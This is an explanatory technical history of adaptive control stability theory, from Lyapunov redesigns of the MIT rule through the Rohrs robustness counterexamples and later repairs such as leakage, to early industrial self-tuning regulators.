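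Parks (1966), in *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, writes that the MIT rule was popular because it gave engineers a ready-made recipe for building adaptive loops, although the recipe rested on a heuristic argument. The loops were generally very difficult to analyse, but analyses of quite simple systems had already shown that certain inputs could make them unstable. Parks used Lyapunov's method to redesign adaptive loops that other engineers had designed with the rule, and published the work in July 1966, sixteen months before the X-15-3 broke up.

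## How did Lyapunov's method make adaptation provably stable?

A designer who used the MIT rule wrote down a plausible adaptation law and then tried to find out whether it was stable. Parks and a few others instead started with an energy-like quantity and chose the adaptation law so that this quantity could never grow. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the underlying idea in 1892. His method proves stability without solving the system's equations, which is useful here because an adaptive loop is nonlinear even when the plant is linear.

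### The energy of a pendulum

Everyone knows that a pendulum with friction eventually hangs still, but one can also prove it without calculating a single swing. Let x be the pendulum's angle from the vertical, v its angular speed, c the friction and n the strength of gravity. With a prime again meaning "rate of change of",

v′ = −c v − n sin x.

The energy is V = v²/2 + n (1 − cos x), where the first part comes from speed and the second from height. Its rate of change is

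V′ = v v′ + n v sin x = −c v².

The gravity terms cancel because gravity only converts height into speed and back. Only friction remains, and it can only remove energy, so a pendulum released from rest at 30 degrees will never swing past 30 degrees. This is true for every positive c and n, so the proof doesn't require their values.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity like V that is zero at the desired state, positive elsewhere nearby, and never increases as the system moves. V′ can be zero for a moment, as it is at the end of each swing, when the pendulum has no speed and loses no energy. Gravity then pulls the pendulum back into motion, and it starts losing energy again. An adaptive controller can lack anything that makes V start decreasing again, and its gain may then settle at the wrong value.

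### The redesigned law

Take the MIT group's problem with one unknown gain, and let the plant and model be first-order lags with the same positive constant a. Control theorists usually write θ for the adjustable gain (k_c in the previous section) and γ for the speed of adaptation. The correct gain is θ* = k_m / k_p. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives the equation for the error:

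e′ = −a e + k_p (θ − θ*) r.

Now add a term for the mistake in the gain to the squared error:

V = e²/2 + k_p (θ − θ*)² / (2γ).

V is never negative, provided that k_p is positive. In hindsight, as Annaswamy and Fradkov remark, the MIT rule used only part of a Lyapunov function, because its cost contained the squared error and nothing about the parameters. The rate of change of the full V is

V′ = −a e² + k_p (θ − θ*) (e r + θ′/γ).

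The designer knows neither k_p nor θ*, and so can't tell whether the second term is positive or negative. But the designer is free to choose θ′, and one choice makes the last bracket zero:

θ′ = −γ e r.

The unknown quantities cancel, leaving V′ = −a e². In this case the new law differs from the MIT rule only in that it multiplies the error by the command r instead of the model's output y_m.

That small change matters because a mistake in the gain enters the error equation multiplied by the present command, r. If the correction also contains the present r, the two effects on V cancel exactly, as the gravity terms do for the pendulum. The MIT rule instead uses the model's output, which lags the command, so it leaves a remainder that can be positive. An oscillating command can therefore destabilise the MIT rule even on a first-order plant, but not the new law.

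With a constant command, the comparison with a pendulum making small swings is exact:

e″ + a e′ + γ k_p r² e = 0.

This is an oscillator with friction a and stiffness γ k_p r². It is stable for any command, but a larger command makes it stiffer without adding friction. If a and γ k_p are both 1, each cycle shrinks an oscillation to about 3 per cent of its size when the command is 1, but only to 73 per cent when the command is 10.

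*Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design* (Lindorff and Carroll, 1972) describes a remedy that Phillipson proposed in 1968. The controller adds an immediate correction to the slow one. In this example, the gain becomes θ − h e r for some positive h. V′ is then −(a + k_p h r²) e², so the friction grows with the command. With k_p h at 0.1, the oscillation at a command of 10 shrinks to less than 2 per cent of its size each cycle.

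Simulated aircraft also provide some evidence. In *Comparative Study of Two Model Reference, Adaptive Aircraft Control Systems*, Edwards and Garrard compared a Lyapunov-based design with an MIT design at various flight conditions and preferred the response of the Lyapunov-based one.

### What follows from the proof

V never exceeds its starting value, so the error and the gain both stay bounded. If the command is bounded, the model's output is too, and so is the plant's.

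The error also tends to zero. V falls at the rate a e² and can't fall below zero, so the squared error, integrated over all time, is at most V's starting value divided by a. That total could stay finite even if the error kept spiking forever, provided the spikes got shorter fast enough, but a bounded command rules this out by limiting how fast the error can change. The result holds for any positive a, k_p and γ, so no adaptation speed is too high, at least on this plant.

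The designer can't tell from the proof alone how large the error may become before it converges to zero. Suppose again that k_p is 2, k_m is 1 and the gain starts at 1 instead of 0.5, with no initial error. The bound on the error is then 0.71 if γ is 1, but 7.1 if γ is 0.01. Calculating either figure requires k_p, which the designer doesn't know. A designer who knows a range for k_p can calculate the worst case, but that error may be larger than an airframe can withstand.

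The proof also does not establish how long convergence takes. Lindorff (1969), in *Adaptive Control of Multivariable Systems*, extended Parks's design to plants with several inputs and found that choosing constants that gave a reasonable convergence time was not always simple. With several inputs, each control may also have to correct the side effects of the others, and these corrections form feedback loops that can themselves be unstable.

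Finally, the new law does not guarantee that the gain reaches its correct value. Like the MIT rule, it stops adapting when the pilot centres the stick. A steady command can determine one unknown gain but not two. Suppose the plant is y′ = −y + u and the model is y_m′ = −2 y_m + 2r, and the controller sets u to a command gain times r minus a feedback gain times y. The correct gains are 2 and 1. But under a steady command of 1, gains of 1 and 0 also hold the output at 1, so there is no error to correct. The plant then responds half as fast as the model, but the error appears only when the pilot next moves the stick.

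Finding all the parameters requires persistent excitation, an input varied enough to tell them apart. Lindorff and Carroll cite a theorem showing that a periodic command with enough different frequencies is sufficient. But Valavani (1980) reports in *Stability and Convergence of Adaptive Control Algorithms* that in simulations of the available algorithms, the parameters almost never converged to their correct values, even though the output error went to zero. That is acceptable if the only goal is to follow the model, but it means a designer can't infer the plant's properties from the controller's gains.

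### Did the crash prompt the theory?

The first Lyapunov designs came well before the accident. Lindorff and Carroll credit three sources, the earliest being E. R. Rang's report *Adaptive Controllers Derived by Stability Considerations*, dated 9 May 1962. The report came from Minneapolis-Honeywell, which built the MH-96, less than five months after that controller first flew on the X-15. The MH-96 adjusted its gain by a different principle, so the report doesn't show that Honeywell had a proof for the MH-96 and ignored it.

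Annaswamy and Fradkov begin their own list with Grayson in 1963. That year Donalson and Leondes also applied Lyapunov's method to an adaptive system, but Lindorff and Carroll class that design with the gradient methods, which did not guarantee global stability. Shackcloth and Butchart presented a Lyapunov design at a symposium in Teddington, England, in September 1965, and Parks extended it in his July 1966 paper. In the Soviet Union, Yakubovich worked independently on the same problem for controllers that act at regular intervals, and published in 1968 and 1972.

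The accident could still have motivated the later work, but there is no good evidence that it did. Annaswamy and Fradkov present the stability theory as a response to the MIT rule's instability, which is also the reason Parks gave. NASA funded Lindorff's 1969 paper and the 1972 survey, and neither mentions the crash. The US Air Force supported much of the work that led to the general proofs. The funders' private reasons may have included the X-15, but the published papers give technical reasons.

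### Why the simple proof did not extend to most plants

The derivation above relies on a plant that responds to its input without much delay. Control theorists measure this by the relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. In a transfer function, it is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. A sudden input to a first-order lag changes the output's rate at once, so the relative degree is one. A sudden push on a weight on a spring changes its acceleration at once but its speed only gradually, so the relative degree is two when the output is the weight's position.

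Roll rate has relative degree one if the input is the position of the control surfaces, but at least two if the input is the command to a hydraulic actuator with its own lag. The simplest Lyapunov law therefore did not cover even a basic model of the X-15 that included actuator lag, let alone slack linkages and rate limits.

The weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let the friction, stiffness, k_p and k_m all be 1, let γ be 0.5, and use the law θ′ = −γ e r. With a constant command, this gives the same error equation as the MIT rule did in the previous section, and the loop again becomes unstable when the command rises from 1 to 2. To obtain a proof, the designer has to include the error's rate of change in V, and the cancellation then requires a different law, such as

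θ′ = −γ (e/2 + e′) r.

This is stable for every bounded command. But the controller now needs e′, and differentiating a measurement to get it amplifies the noise. A ripple of only 0.01 degrees per second at 50 cycles per second has a derivative that swings between −3.1 and 3.1 degrees per second squared, which could easily swamp the real signal.

Parks found that the controller didn't need derivatives if the plant was "positive real", meaning that it is stable and its output never leads or lags a sinusoidal input by more than 90 degrees. A plant of relative degree two approaches a lag of 180 degrees at high frequencies, so it isn't positive real. By 1970 Monopoli and Gilbart had a design that no longer needed measurements of the plant's whole internal state, but it still needed derivatives of the output error. The number of derivatives it needed was one less than the plant's relative degree.

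### Monopoli's augmented error

In 1974 Monopoli proposed a way to avoid the derivatives. When a plant responds slowly, the current error reflects the gain the controller used earlier. The adaptation law treats the error as a result of the present gain, so it overcorrects. Monopoli's controller compensates by adding a calculated signal to the measured error and using the sum, called the augmented error, to adapt the gain.

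Suppose the plant is a pure delay of one second, the command is a steady 1 and the correct gain is 0.5. The gain was 1 a second ago and is now 0.6. The output is still 1, so the measured error is 0.5. But the controller stores its past gains, so it can calculate that the change from 1 to 0.6 will lower the output by 0.4. The augmented error is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is the error the present gain would have produced if the controller had used it all along.

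In general, let W stand for the plant's lag, so that W[r] is the lagged command, and take k_p as 1. The measured error is W[(θ − θ*) r]. The controller adds θ W[r] − W[θ r], which it can compute without knowing θ*. The sum is

augmented error = (θ − θ*) W[r].

A mistake in the gain now affects the augmented error immediately, whatever the relative degree, so a simple law can make V fall again.

But this V contains the augmented error, not the real one. The two are equal if the gain is constant, but may differ greatly if the gain changes while the signals are large. The argument could also become circular when the adjustable gains include feedback gains, because the signals that drive the adaptation then include the plant's output, and one can't assume that the output is bounded while trying to prove it.

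In June 1978, Feuer, Barmish and Morse published an objection in *An Unstable Dynamical System Associated with Model Reference Adaptive Control*. They applied an artificial signal, whose swings grew larger and faster, to the equations in Monopoli's proof. The augmented error and the parameter error stayed bounded, as they should, but another signal in the controller grew without limit.

This example did not show Monopoli's controller going unstable, because the controller itself generates the signal and might never generate one like that. Feuer and colleagues said so, and concluded only that a valid proof would have to be much more elaborate and account for how the signal arises.

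### The proofs of 1978 to 1980

Two months later, Feuer and Morse (1978) published such a proof in *Adaptive Control of Single-Input, Single-Output Linear Systems*. They believed their adaptive controller was the first with proven global stability for a reasonably large class of linear plants. It kept every signal and gain bounded from any starting condition and drove the output error to zero. In their view, Monopoli's stability arguments contained errors, and Parks's analysis was incomplete and limited to relative degree one.

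For higher relative degrees, Feuer and Morse used filters like Monopoli's and added a control signal solely to guarantee stability. The formula for this signal was long, and they called the controller "admittedly complex". They did not know whether the plant would remain stable without the extra signal. Valavani wrote that the controller was so complex that it could not be used in practice.

Narendra and Valavani had meanwhile designed a simpler controller, but in 1978 they could only conjecture that it was stable. In April 1979, Narendra, Lin and Valavani proved that a modified version was stable. It had an added feedback term, which ensures that the integral of the squared speed of adaptation over all time is finite.

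This supplied the missing step in the proof by limiting the difference between the real error and the augmented one. As the adaptation slows, that difference becomes a shrinking fraction of the largest output so far. Suppose the fraction has fallen to a tenth, and everything else contributes at most 10 to the output. The largest output is then at most 10 plus a tenth of itself, or about 11.1. The output therefore cannot grow without limit, and the simple Lyapunov argument can then finish the proof.

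Morse had given another proof in March 1979. Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines had dealt with digital controllers in November 1978, using three very simple algorithms derived from optimisation rather than Lyapunov designs. Two of them adjust the parameter estimates by projection, which roughly means moving the estimates to the nearest values that fit the latest measurement. Valavani was surprised to find that these algorithms also satisfied a positive-real condition, which their designers had not imposed. The three groups' papers appeared one after another in the same journal in 1980, and Egardt, Fuchs, de Larminat and Gawthrop published further proofs around the same time.

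### What the proofs assume

Åström, writing in 1985, listed four assumptions that were crucial to these proofs:

- The designer knows the plant's relative degree. For a digital controller, this means knowing the delay to within one sampling period.
- The designer knows the sign of the plant's gain. If k_p is negative when the designer thinks it is positive, every correction goes the wrong way.
- The controller's model is at least as complex as the real plant. Åström called this very restrictive, because engineers base almost all control systems on strongly simplified models.
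- The plant's zeros are stable. An aircraft's altitude often breaks this rule, because raising the nose pushes the tail down and the aircraft sinks slightly before it climbs. To make such a plant follow a model exactly, the controller would have to cancel the zeros, and its output would grow without limit while the tracking looked perfect.

Mathematicians later removed the second assumption, at least in principle. In 1983 Nussbaum proved that a controller could stabilise a first-order plant even when the sign of the plant's gain was unknown. The feedback gain is θ² cos θ, and θ keeps rising while there is an error, so the gain alternates between positive and negative, reaching larger values each time. Åström simulated the scheme starting with the wrong sign, and it recovered, but he warned that it could produce quite violent control movements.

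The proofs also assume a linear plant with unknown but constant parameters, and Valavani notes that they leave out noise. A descending aircraft's parameters change constantly. A designer could still hope that a proof for constant parameters would carry over to slowly changing ones, but the theorems of 1978 to 1980 did not establish how slow the change had to be.

Åström raised a more awkward point about the first two assumptions. A designer who knows the relative degree and the sign of the gain also knows the plant's phase at high frequencies. If the zeros are stable, the designer can then use a fixed high-gain controller that copes with the unknown parameters without adaptation. An adaptive controller might still manage with a lower gain. But in many systems, including flexible aircraft, the main difficulty is that engineers don't know how the plant behaves at high frequencies.

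## Why did adaptive controllers with stability proofs still fail?

The proofs of 1978 to 1980 were correct, but they assumed a plant with no disturbances and no unmodelled dynamics, the fast behaviour that the designer's equations leave out. Every real plant has both. In 1982 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani (who had co-written one of the proofs), Michael Athans and Gunter Stein at MIT simulated a provably stable controller with both present.

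### The Rohrs simulations

The group presented its first results in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982) and corrected them in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The numbers below come from the 1983 paper.

The designer assumes that the plant is the first-order lag 2/(s + 1) and wants it to behave like the model 3/(s + 3), which responds three times as fast. The controller multiplies the command by one adjustable gain and subtracts the output multiplied by another. If the assumption is right, a command gain of 1.5 and a feedback gain of 1 make the plant match the model, and the Lyapunov proof applies.

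The real plant also contains the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a fast, well-damped component that hardly affects slow signals. It adds less than 8 degrees of lag at 1 radian per second, but 94 degrees at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.6 cycles per second), which brings the plant's total lag to 180 degrees. The assumed plant is stable with any positive feedback gain, but the real one becomes unstable above about 17. The simulations started with a feedback gain of 0.65, far below that limit, and a command gain of 1.14.

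| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | feedback gain drifts until the loop fails |
| 0 | constant 3 | feedback gain drifts until the loop fails |

In another run, the group replaced the fast component with a less damped one, 100/(s² + 8s + 100). The critical gain was then only about 4.4, and a disturbance of 0.1 sin 8t was enough to make the loop fail.

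The 1982 paper had reported failures from disturbances of a few millionths. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic found errors in those simulations, and the disturbances in the corrected runs were roughly 100,000 to a million times larger. Both mechanisms of failure remained after the correction, but the corrected runs did not support the idea that an immeasurably small disturbance could wreck the system within seconds.

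### High-frequency commands lead to the wrong gains

The first mechanism is phase lag, as it was for the MIT rule. At 16.1 radians per second the output lags by half a cycle, so the adaptation moves the gains the wrong way. In the first simulation the oscillation and the gains grew steadily. The loop formed by the plant and the adaptation then became violently unstable, at gains that would still have been safe if the controller had held them constant.

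The problem also shows up when we calculate the gains that would make the real plant match the model at a single frequency. Adaptation stops only when the error is zero, so under a purely sinusoidal command the gains can settle only at these values.

| Command frequency (radians per second) | Command gain | Feedback gain | Is the loop stable at these gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| very low | 1.70 | 1.2 | yes |
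| 8 | 1.28 | 5.1 | yes |
| 16.1 | 0.00 | 17.0 | on the verge of oscillating |
| 20 | −0.92 | 25.7 | no |

At 8 radians per second, the gains that give zero error are unusual but keep the loop stable, as in the simulation. At 16.1, the only gains that give zero error put the loop at its critical gain, the edge of instability. The small constant part of the command, 0.3, shifts these figures somewhat. With two gains to adjust for a third-order plant, the controller can match the model at one frequency only by matching it badly at others.

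### Disturbances make the gains drift

The second mechanism works at any frequency, including zero. The adaptation law sets a controller gain by multiplying the error by a measured signal and adding up the product over time. If both contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, their product usually has a non-zero average, and the sum grows for as long as the sinusoids last. With in-phase amplitudes of 0.1 and 1, the gain moves by 3 in a minute and by 180 in an hour. Rohrs and colleagues call this an operator of infinite gain because the ratio of its output to its input has no upper limit.

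A disturbance at the output supplies exactly this combination, because it enters both the error and the measured output. The case with a zero command and a constant disturbance of 3 is the easiest to follow. The model's output is zero, so the error equals the measured output, and

rate of change of feedback gain = (measured output)².

The gain can only rise, because a square is never negative. The plant settles much faster than the gain changes, so the measured output stays close to 3 / (1 + 2F), where F is the feedback gain. The output falls from 1.3 at the start to 0.09 when F reaches 17, which takes about 800 seconds. The error keeps shrinking during that time, so the controller appears to be improving until it goes unstable.

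The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance. With a disturbance of 0.3, the same drift would take about 22 hours, so a short test could easily miss it.

Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the drift to windup, a familiar problem in ordinary controllers that add up an error over time. If something prevents the error from reaching zero, the sum keeps growing. But a disturbance can't make an ordinary linear controller unstable, because it doesn't change the controller's gains.

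### Why the proofs did not exclude these failures

The proof for this controller requires a positive real loop, which has a phase lag of at most 90 degrees. In such a loop, the infinite gain in the adaptation does no harm, because the proof depends only on phase lag and holds for any gain. The assumed plant has a relative degree of one and meets this condition, but the real plant has a relative degree of three and does not. Stability then depends heavily on the size of the gain, which nothing in the adaptation limits.

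Disturbances undermine the proof in a different way. Without a disturbance, the Lyapunov function V falls whenever there is an error. A disturbance adds a term to V's rate of change that can be positive, and when the error is small this term can outweigh the one that makes V fall. No term pulls the gains back towards their correct values, so they can keep moving.

The theorems' wording may have made them sound stronger than they were. Karafyllis and Krstic (2024), in *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control*, complain that papers on adaptive control use "global asymptotic stability" loosely. Often the proof shows only that the signals stay bounded and the output error eventually goes to zero. It doesn't give a single time limit that holds for all starting conditions of a given size.

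### The dispute

The 1983 report concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". Åström replied in *Analysis of Rohrs Counterexamples to Adaptive Control* (1983) and in a commentary printed with the journal version two years later. He mainly argued that the proofs gave sufficient but not necessary conditions for stability, so a controller that violates an assumption loses the guarantee but may still be stable. Adaptive controllers were already working in industry on plants that, like all others, had unmodelled dynamics.

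Anderson later attributed the failures to ordinary causes: the adaptation was too fast, the signals contained too little information, or the signals were concentrated at frequencies where the designer's model was poor. With a command at 16.1 radians per second, a controller designed for a first-order plant has to adapt using data from the frequencies where the plant least resembles a first-order system.

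These replies deal well with the first mechanism, since a designer can keep fast sinusoids out of the command, as Rohrs's group accepted. They are less convincing about the second, because a designer can't choose the disturbances. Filtering out high frequencies doesn't help either. Rohrs's group found that a filter on the plant's output left the problem unchanged, and a filter on the error only lowered the frequency at which the loop became unstable.

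The critics were also right that the published algorithms had no protection against drift. Working controllers often had some, such as limits on the gains, but the theorems did not cover those controllers. An engineer who trusted the proof would have had no reason to add the limits.

By 1985 the two sides had moved closer together. The journal version of the paper, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), limits its warning to the algorithms as published and says that engineers need to find out how working adaptive systems differ from the theoretical ones. Rohrs, Stein and Åström co-wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* the same year. According to *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples*, a later digital adaptive algorithm stabilises the example's plant and follows the sinusoidal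 command.

### Bursting

A controller can also fail temporarily and then recover. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this behaviour, called bursting, with an example that Anderson analysed in 1985. The version here uses invented numbers. The plant acts in steps:

next output = 0.5 × present output + control.

The controller has two adjustable parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and sets

control = −θ₁ × present output + θ₂ × desired next output.

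The correct values are θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1, but a steady command can't determine both parameters. If the desired output is always 1, any pair with θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5 holds the output at 1, so small disturbances push the parameters along this line and nothing pushes them back.

If the two parameters drift to 1.6 and 2.1, a deviation from the desired output is multiplied by 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1 at each step, so it changes sign and grows by 10 per cent. A deviation of 0.01 grows to about 1 in 48 steps. This oscillation gives the controller data varied enough to tell the two parameters apart, and it moves them back to safe values. The oscillation then dies away and the drift begins again. The system may work perfectly for a long time between bursts of oscillation.

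### Persistent excitation

The cause of bursting is a lack of persistent excitation. Let φ be the list of signals that the adjustable parameters multiply, and let m be any combination of parameter mistakes, scaled to unit length. The product m·φ is the effect of that mistake on the control. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a level α > 0 such that, for every m,

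integral of (m·φ)² over any window of length T ≥ α.

In other words, no mistake can stay hidden for longer than T. For a controller that acts in steps, a sum replaces the integral.

In the bursting example, φ is (−1, 1) at every step when the output follows the command. If both parameters are too large by the same amount, the errors cancel and m·φ stays at zero. The parameters drift in exactly this direction. If the desired output instead repeats the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1, the sum over four steps is 4 for every possible m, so any parameter error can be detected.

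Excitation lets the controller identify the parameters and also gives it some protection against disturbances. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite a 1986 result that the controller's signals stay bounded if the level of excitation exceeds the largest disturbance by a certain factor. The same work shows that with too little excitation, some disturbances drive a gain to infinity.

But the excitation must be at the right frequencies. The command 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t is varied enough to identify two parameters, but it destabilises the Rohrs plant. The 1985 version of the Rohrs paper therefore calls for excitation at low frequencies and warns against treating excitation as "a panacea". Some systems can't tolerate any excitation; an airliner's autopilot, for example, can't rock the aircraft throughout a flight to keep its parameters accurate.

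### Dead zones, projection and normalisation

Most of the repairs developed in the 1980s changed the adaptation law instead of the command. One of them, the dead zone, switches adaptation off when the error is small enough that a disturbance alone could have caused it. In the Rohrs simulation with a constant disturbance of 3, a dead zone of 0.5 would stop the feedback gain at 2.5, well below the critical value of 17, but an error of up to 0.5 may remain permanently. The designer also has to know roughly how large the disturbance is, because a dead zone of 0.05 would not have stopped the drift until the gain reached about 30, past the critical value.

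Projection keeps the parameters inside a set chosen beforehand by cancelling any outward movement once a gain reaches the boundary. A limit of 5 on the feedback gain would have prevented the drift from destabilising the first Rohrs plant, while leaving ample room around the correct value of 1. But the same limit fails on the version with the less damped component, whose critical gain is 4.4. The designer must know enough about the unmodelled dynamics to exclude the dangerous gains and enough about the plant to include the right ones. Within the set, the gains can still drift and the error can still burst.

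Normalisation, which reduces the MIT rule's trouble with large commands, also helps against unmodelled dynamics. The errors these dynamics cause grow with the signals, but dividing them by the signals' size keeps them bounded, so designers can analyse them much like an ordinary disturbance. However, adaptation slows when the signals are large, which may be when the plant most needs correction. Normalisation also doesn't stop slow drift, so designers combine it with one of the other repairs.

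Specialists disagreed about how much these proofs had established. P. P. Khargonekar and R. Ortega wrote in 1989 that the proofs in four papers on normalised controllers had not established a robustness margin that stayed above zero. *Reply to 'Comments on the robust stability analysis of adaptive controllers'* (1990), by a co-author of two of the papers, defended the results as correct.

### What leakage gives up

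Leakage is the most popular repair, according to Karafyllis and Krstic, who show its effects on a plant with one unknown parameter. Leaving out a cubic term in their controller that makes little difference here, the plant and the controller are

y′ = 3y + u + d, with u = −(1 + θ)y and θ′ = 10y².

The controller is not given the value 3, which makes the plant unstable by itself. The loop is stable when θ exceeds 2. With no disturbance d, and with y starting at 0.5 and θ at 0, y rises to about 0.8 and then falls to zero, while θ settles at about 4.5. With d = 2 sin πt, however, y never stays at zero, and θ rises forever.

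The remedy, known as σ-modification, adds a term that constantly pulls θ towards zero:

θ′ = 10y² − σθ.

Now θ can't grow without limit, because the leak grows with it. Without a disturbance, though, if y were zero, θ would leak away until it fell below 2 and the plant became unstable again. The system can settle only where θ equals 2 and the two terms balance, so 10y² = 2σ. The output then stays at √(0.2σ) or −√(0.2σ). The table gives approximate values.

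| Leak σ | Final error without a disturbance | Gain θ with the disturbance 2 sin πt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 after 100 seconds, 40 after 1,000, no limit |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | settles near 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | settles near 3.4 |

Less leakage reduces the final error but lets the gain rise further. The designer can't calculate the final error beforehand because it depends on the unknown parameter. If that parameter were 30 instead of 3, the error with leakage σ at 0.5 would be about 1.2.

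A weak leak can also cause a burst. With σ at 0.05 and no disturbance, the output first falls almost to zero while the leak slowly reduces θ. About 40 seconds later, with θ well below 2, the output jumps to about 0.4 before the gain recovers. Later bursts are smaller, and the output gradually settles at 0.10.

An alternative called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error. The leak stops when the error is zero, so the system can again settle at zero error. But the leak gives weaker protection when the error is small, which is when slow drift causes damage.

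Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that leakage is equivalent to penalising large parameters in the quantity that the controller minimises. Machine learning researchers use the same technique and call it regularisation.

### What the repaired theorems guarantee

If the plant matches the designer's equations apart from a bounded disturbance, the repaired theorems guarantee that all signals and gains stay bounded and that the error ends up within some distance of zero. Unmodelled dynamics and time delays are considerably harder to cover, because their effects depend on the plant's own motion and have no limit known in advance. Many of the results hold only if the plant starts close enough to the desired state. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues removed that restriction in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* by using projection, but only for linear plants whose entire state the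 controller can measure.

A proof that a signal stays bounded doesn't show that it stays small. For the leakage example with σ at 0.5, the theorem by Karafyllis and Krstic guarantees that the output and the error in θ, taken together, eventually stay below about 12, but the output actually swings by about 0.6. During the first seconds, the theorem allows values above 20. A limit about 20 times the real motion is of little use to an engineer, and calculating it still requires the unknown parameter, as it did with the original proofs.

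The theory now also addresses one fault that was important in the X-15 crash. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe adaptive controllers for actuators with limits on both travel and speed. Like the 2008 X-15 redesign, which handled only travel limits, these controllers remove from the error the effect of any movement the actuator could not deliver, and then adapt. This keeps the gains bounded, but bounded gains no longer guarantee that the plant's motion is bounded. That requires a separate proof, because an actuator at its limit may be too weak to stabilize an unstable plant.

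Recent work has improved the final error in particular. Karafyllis and Krstic describe a controller that combines a dead zone, adaptation that slows as the gain grows, and extra damping at large errors. The designer chooses the size of the final error, which no longer depends on the unknown parameter. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) extends this approach to unmodelled dynamics that act on the plant at the same point as the control. It calls this a special class of systems and leaves open which other nonlinear plants allow such guarantees.

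*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a wide range of nonlinear plants with random noise, provided the unmodelled part stays below a certain threshold. If the controller models the plant with a neural network, the unmodelled part includes the network's approximation error. A larger network can reduce that error, but it may also react more sharply to small changes in its input. This lowers the threshold, so making the model more accurate can weaken the guarantee.

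For some plants, no adaptive controller can guarantee stability. *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent* (2026) covers plants whose next output is an unknown coefficient times a power of the present output, plus the control and a disturbance. If the exponent can be 4 or more, no controller can guarantee that the output stays bounded.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the disturbance has a size of about 1. After each step, the controller can work out the coefficient to within about 1 divided by the previous output raised to the exponent. Multiplying that uncertainty by the present output raised to the same exponent gives roughly how far off the next output may be. Starting from outputs of 10 and 100, an exponent of 3 gives next outputs of at worst 1,000, 1,000 and 1, so the controller learns fast enough to regain control. With an exponent of 4,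 the next outputs can be 10,000 and 100,000,000, because the output grows faster than the controller's estimate improves.

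## How have adaptive controllers been used since, with and without proofs?

By the end of 1974, engineers had run adaptive controllers on paper machines, an ore crusher and oil tankers, before the general stability proofs of 1978 to 1980. The published trials mostly went well. In November 2022, NASA launched the Space Launch System, a rocket with an adaptive component that lowers the gain when it detects an oscillation, as the MH-96 did. Only part of that component has a stability proof.

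### The self-tuning regulator

The controller in the industrial trials was the self-tuning regulator, which Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark of the Lund Institute of Technology in Sweden published in 1973. At each step, it fits a simple model of the plant to past measurements by least squares, which means choosing the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. It then applies the control that would be best if the model were exact, usually the one that would minimize the variance of the output.

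Paper mills had a commercial reason to want smaller fluctuations in their product. A customer accepts a batch if only a small fraction of it falls outside agreed limits. Åström (1975), in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications*, points out that a manufacturer with smaller fluctuations can aim closer to the limit, which saves energy and raw material.

Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, illustrates the method with a plant that obeys

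y(t+1) = −a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t+1) + c e(t).

Here y is the output, u is the control, and e is a random disturbance that has an after-effect of size c one step later. The controller uses a simpler model that leaves out the after-effect and sets b to 1. It estimates one number, α, in place of a, and applies the control u = αy.

Suppose that a is −0.9, b is 1 and c is −0.3 (invented numbers). Without control, the output's variance is 2.9 times that of the disturbance. The best possible control, u = −0.6y, reduces the ratio to 1. Least squares gives a biased estimate of a because the model leaves out the after-effect. But Åström and Wittenmark showed that if the estimate, α, converges and the loop is stable, it settles at −0.6, the gain that gives the best possible control. Using the true value, −0.9, would make the variance 9 per cent higher.

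This theorem gives the limit of the estimate if it converges, but doesn't show that the estimate will converge or that the plant will behave acceptably in the meantime.

### An ore crusher and a telephone line

Between December 1972 and February 1973, a computer in Lund controlled an ore crusher in Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, over about 1,800 kilometres of public telephone line. *Control of an Ore Crusher* (Borisson and Syding, 1973) describes the trial. The controller adjusted the flow of ore every 20 seconds to keep the crusher's power steady. Ore took 42 seconds to reach the crusher, and lumps that were still too large took another 74 seconds to go round again. With a constant feed, the power had varied between 92 and 228 kilowatts.

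Higher power crushes more ore, but if the power gets too high, the motor switches off and workers have to clear the machine. The plant's ordinary controller was usually set to about 170 kilowatts. The self-tuning regulator ran at 200 kilowatts, and in one recorded run the power averaged 198 with a standard deviation of about 20. The regulator's parameters generally settled within 20 minutes.

Borisson and Syding recommended the regulator, although they said that a detailed comparison would need longer runs. The larger flow sometimes filled the crusher to the top with ore, which triggered the automatic switch-off. This had rarely happened with the ordinary controller because it mostly worked with less ore.

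The regulator had already controlled moisture on paper machines. In *An Industrial Application of a Self-Tuning Regulator*, Borisson and Wittenmark report very good results at start-up and in steady running.

### A supertanker in a gale

The most informative early trial took place on the *Sea Swift*, a 329-metre oil tanker, on a voyage from the Persian Gulf to Cape Town in October 1974. *The Sea Swift Experiments October 1974* (Källström, 1975) reports 70 experiments, including 46 in which the adaptive autopilot held a straight course. The final version of the autopilot moved the rudder every 15 seconds and was designed to remove a course error within 90 seconds.

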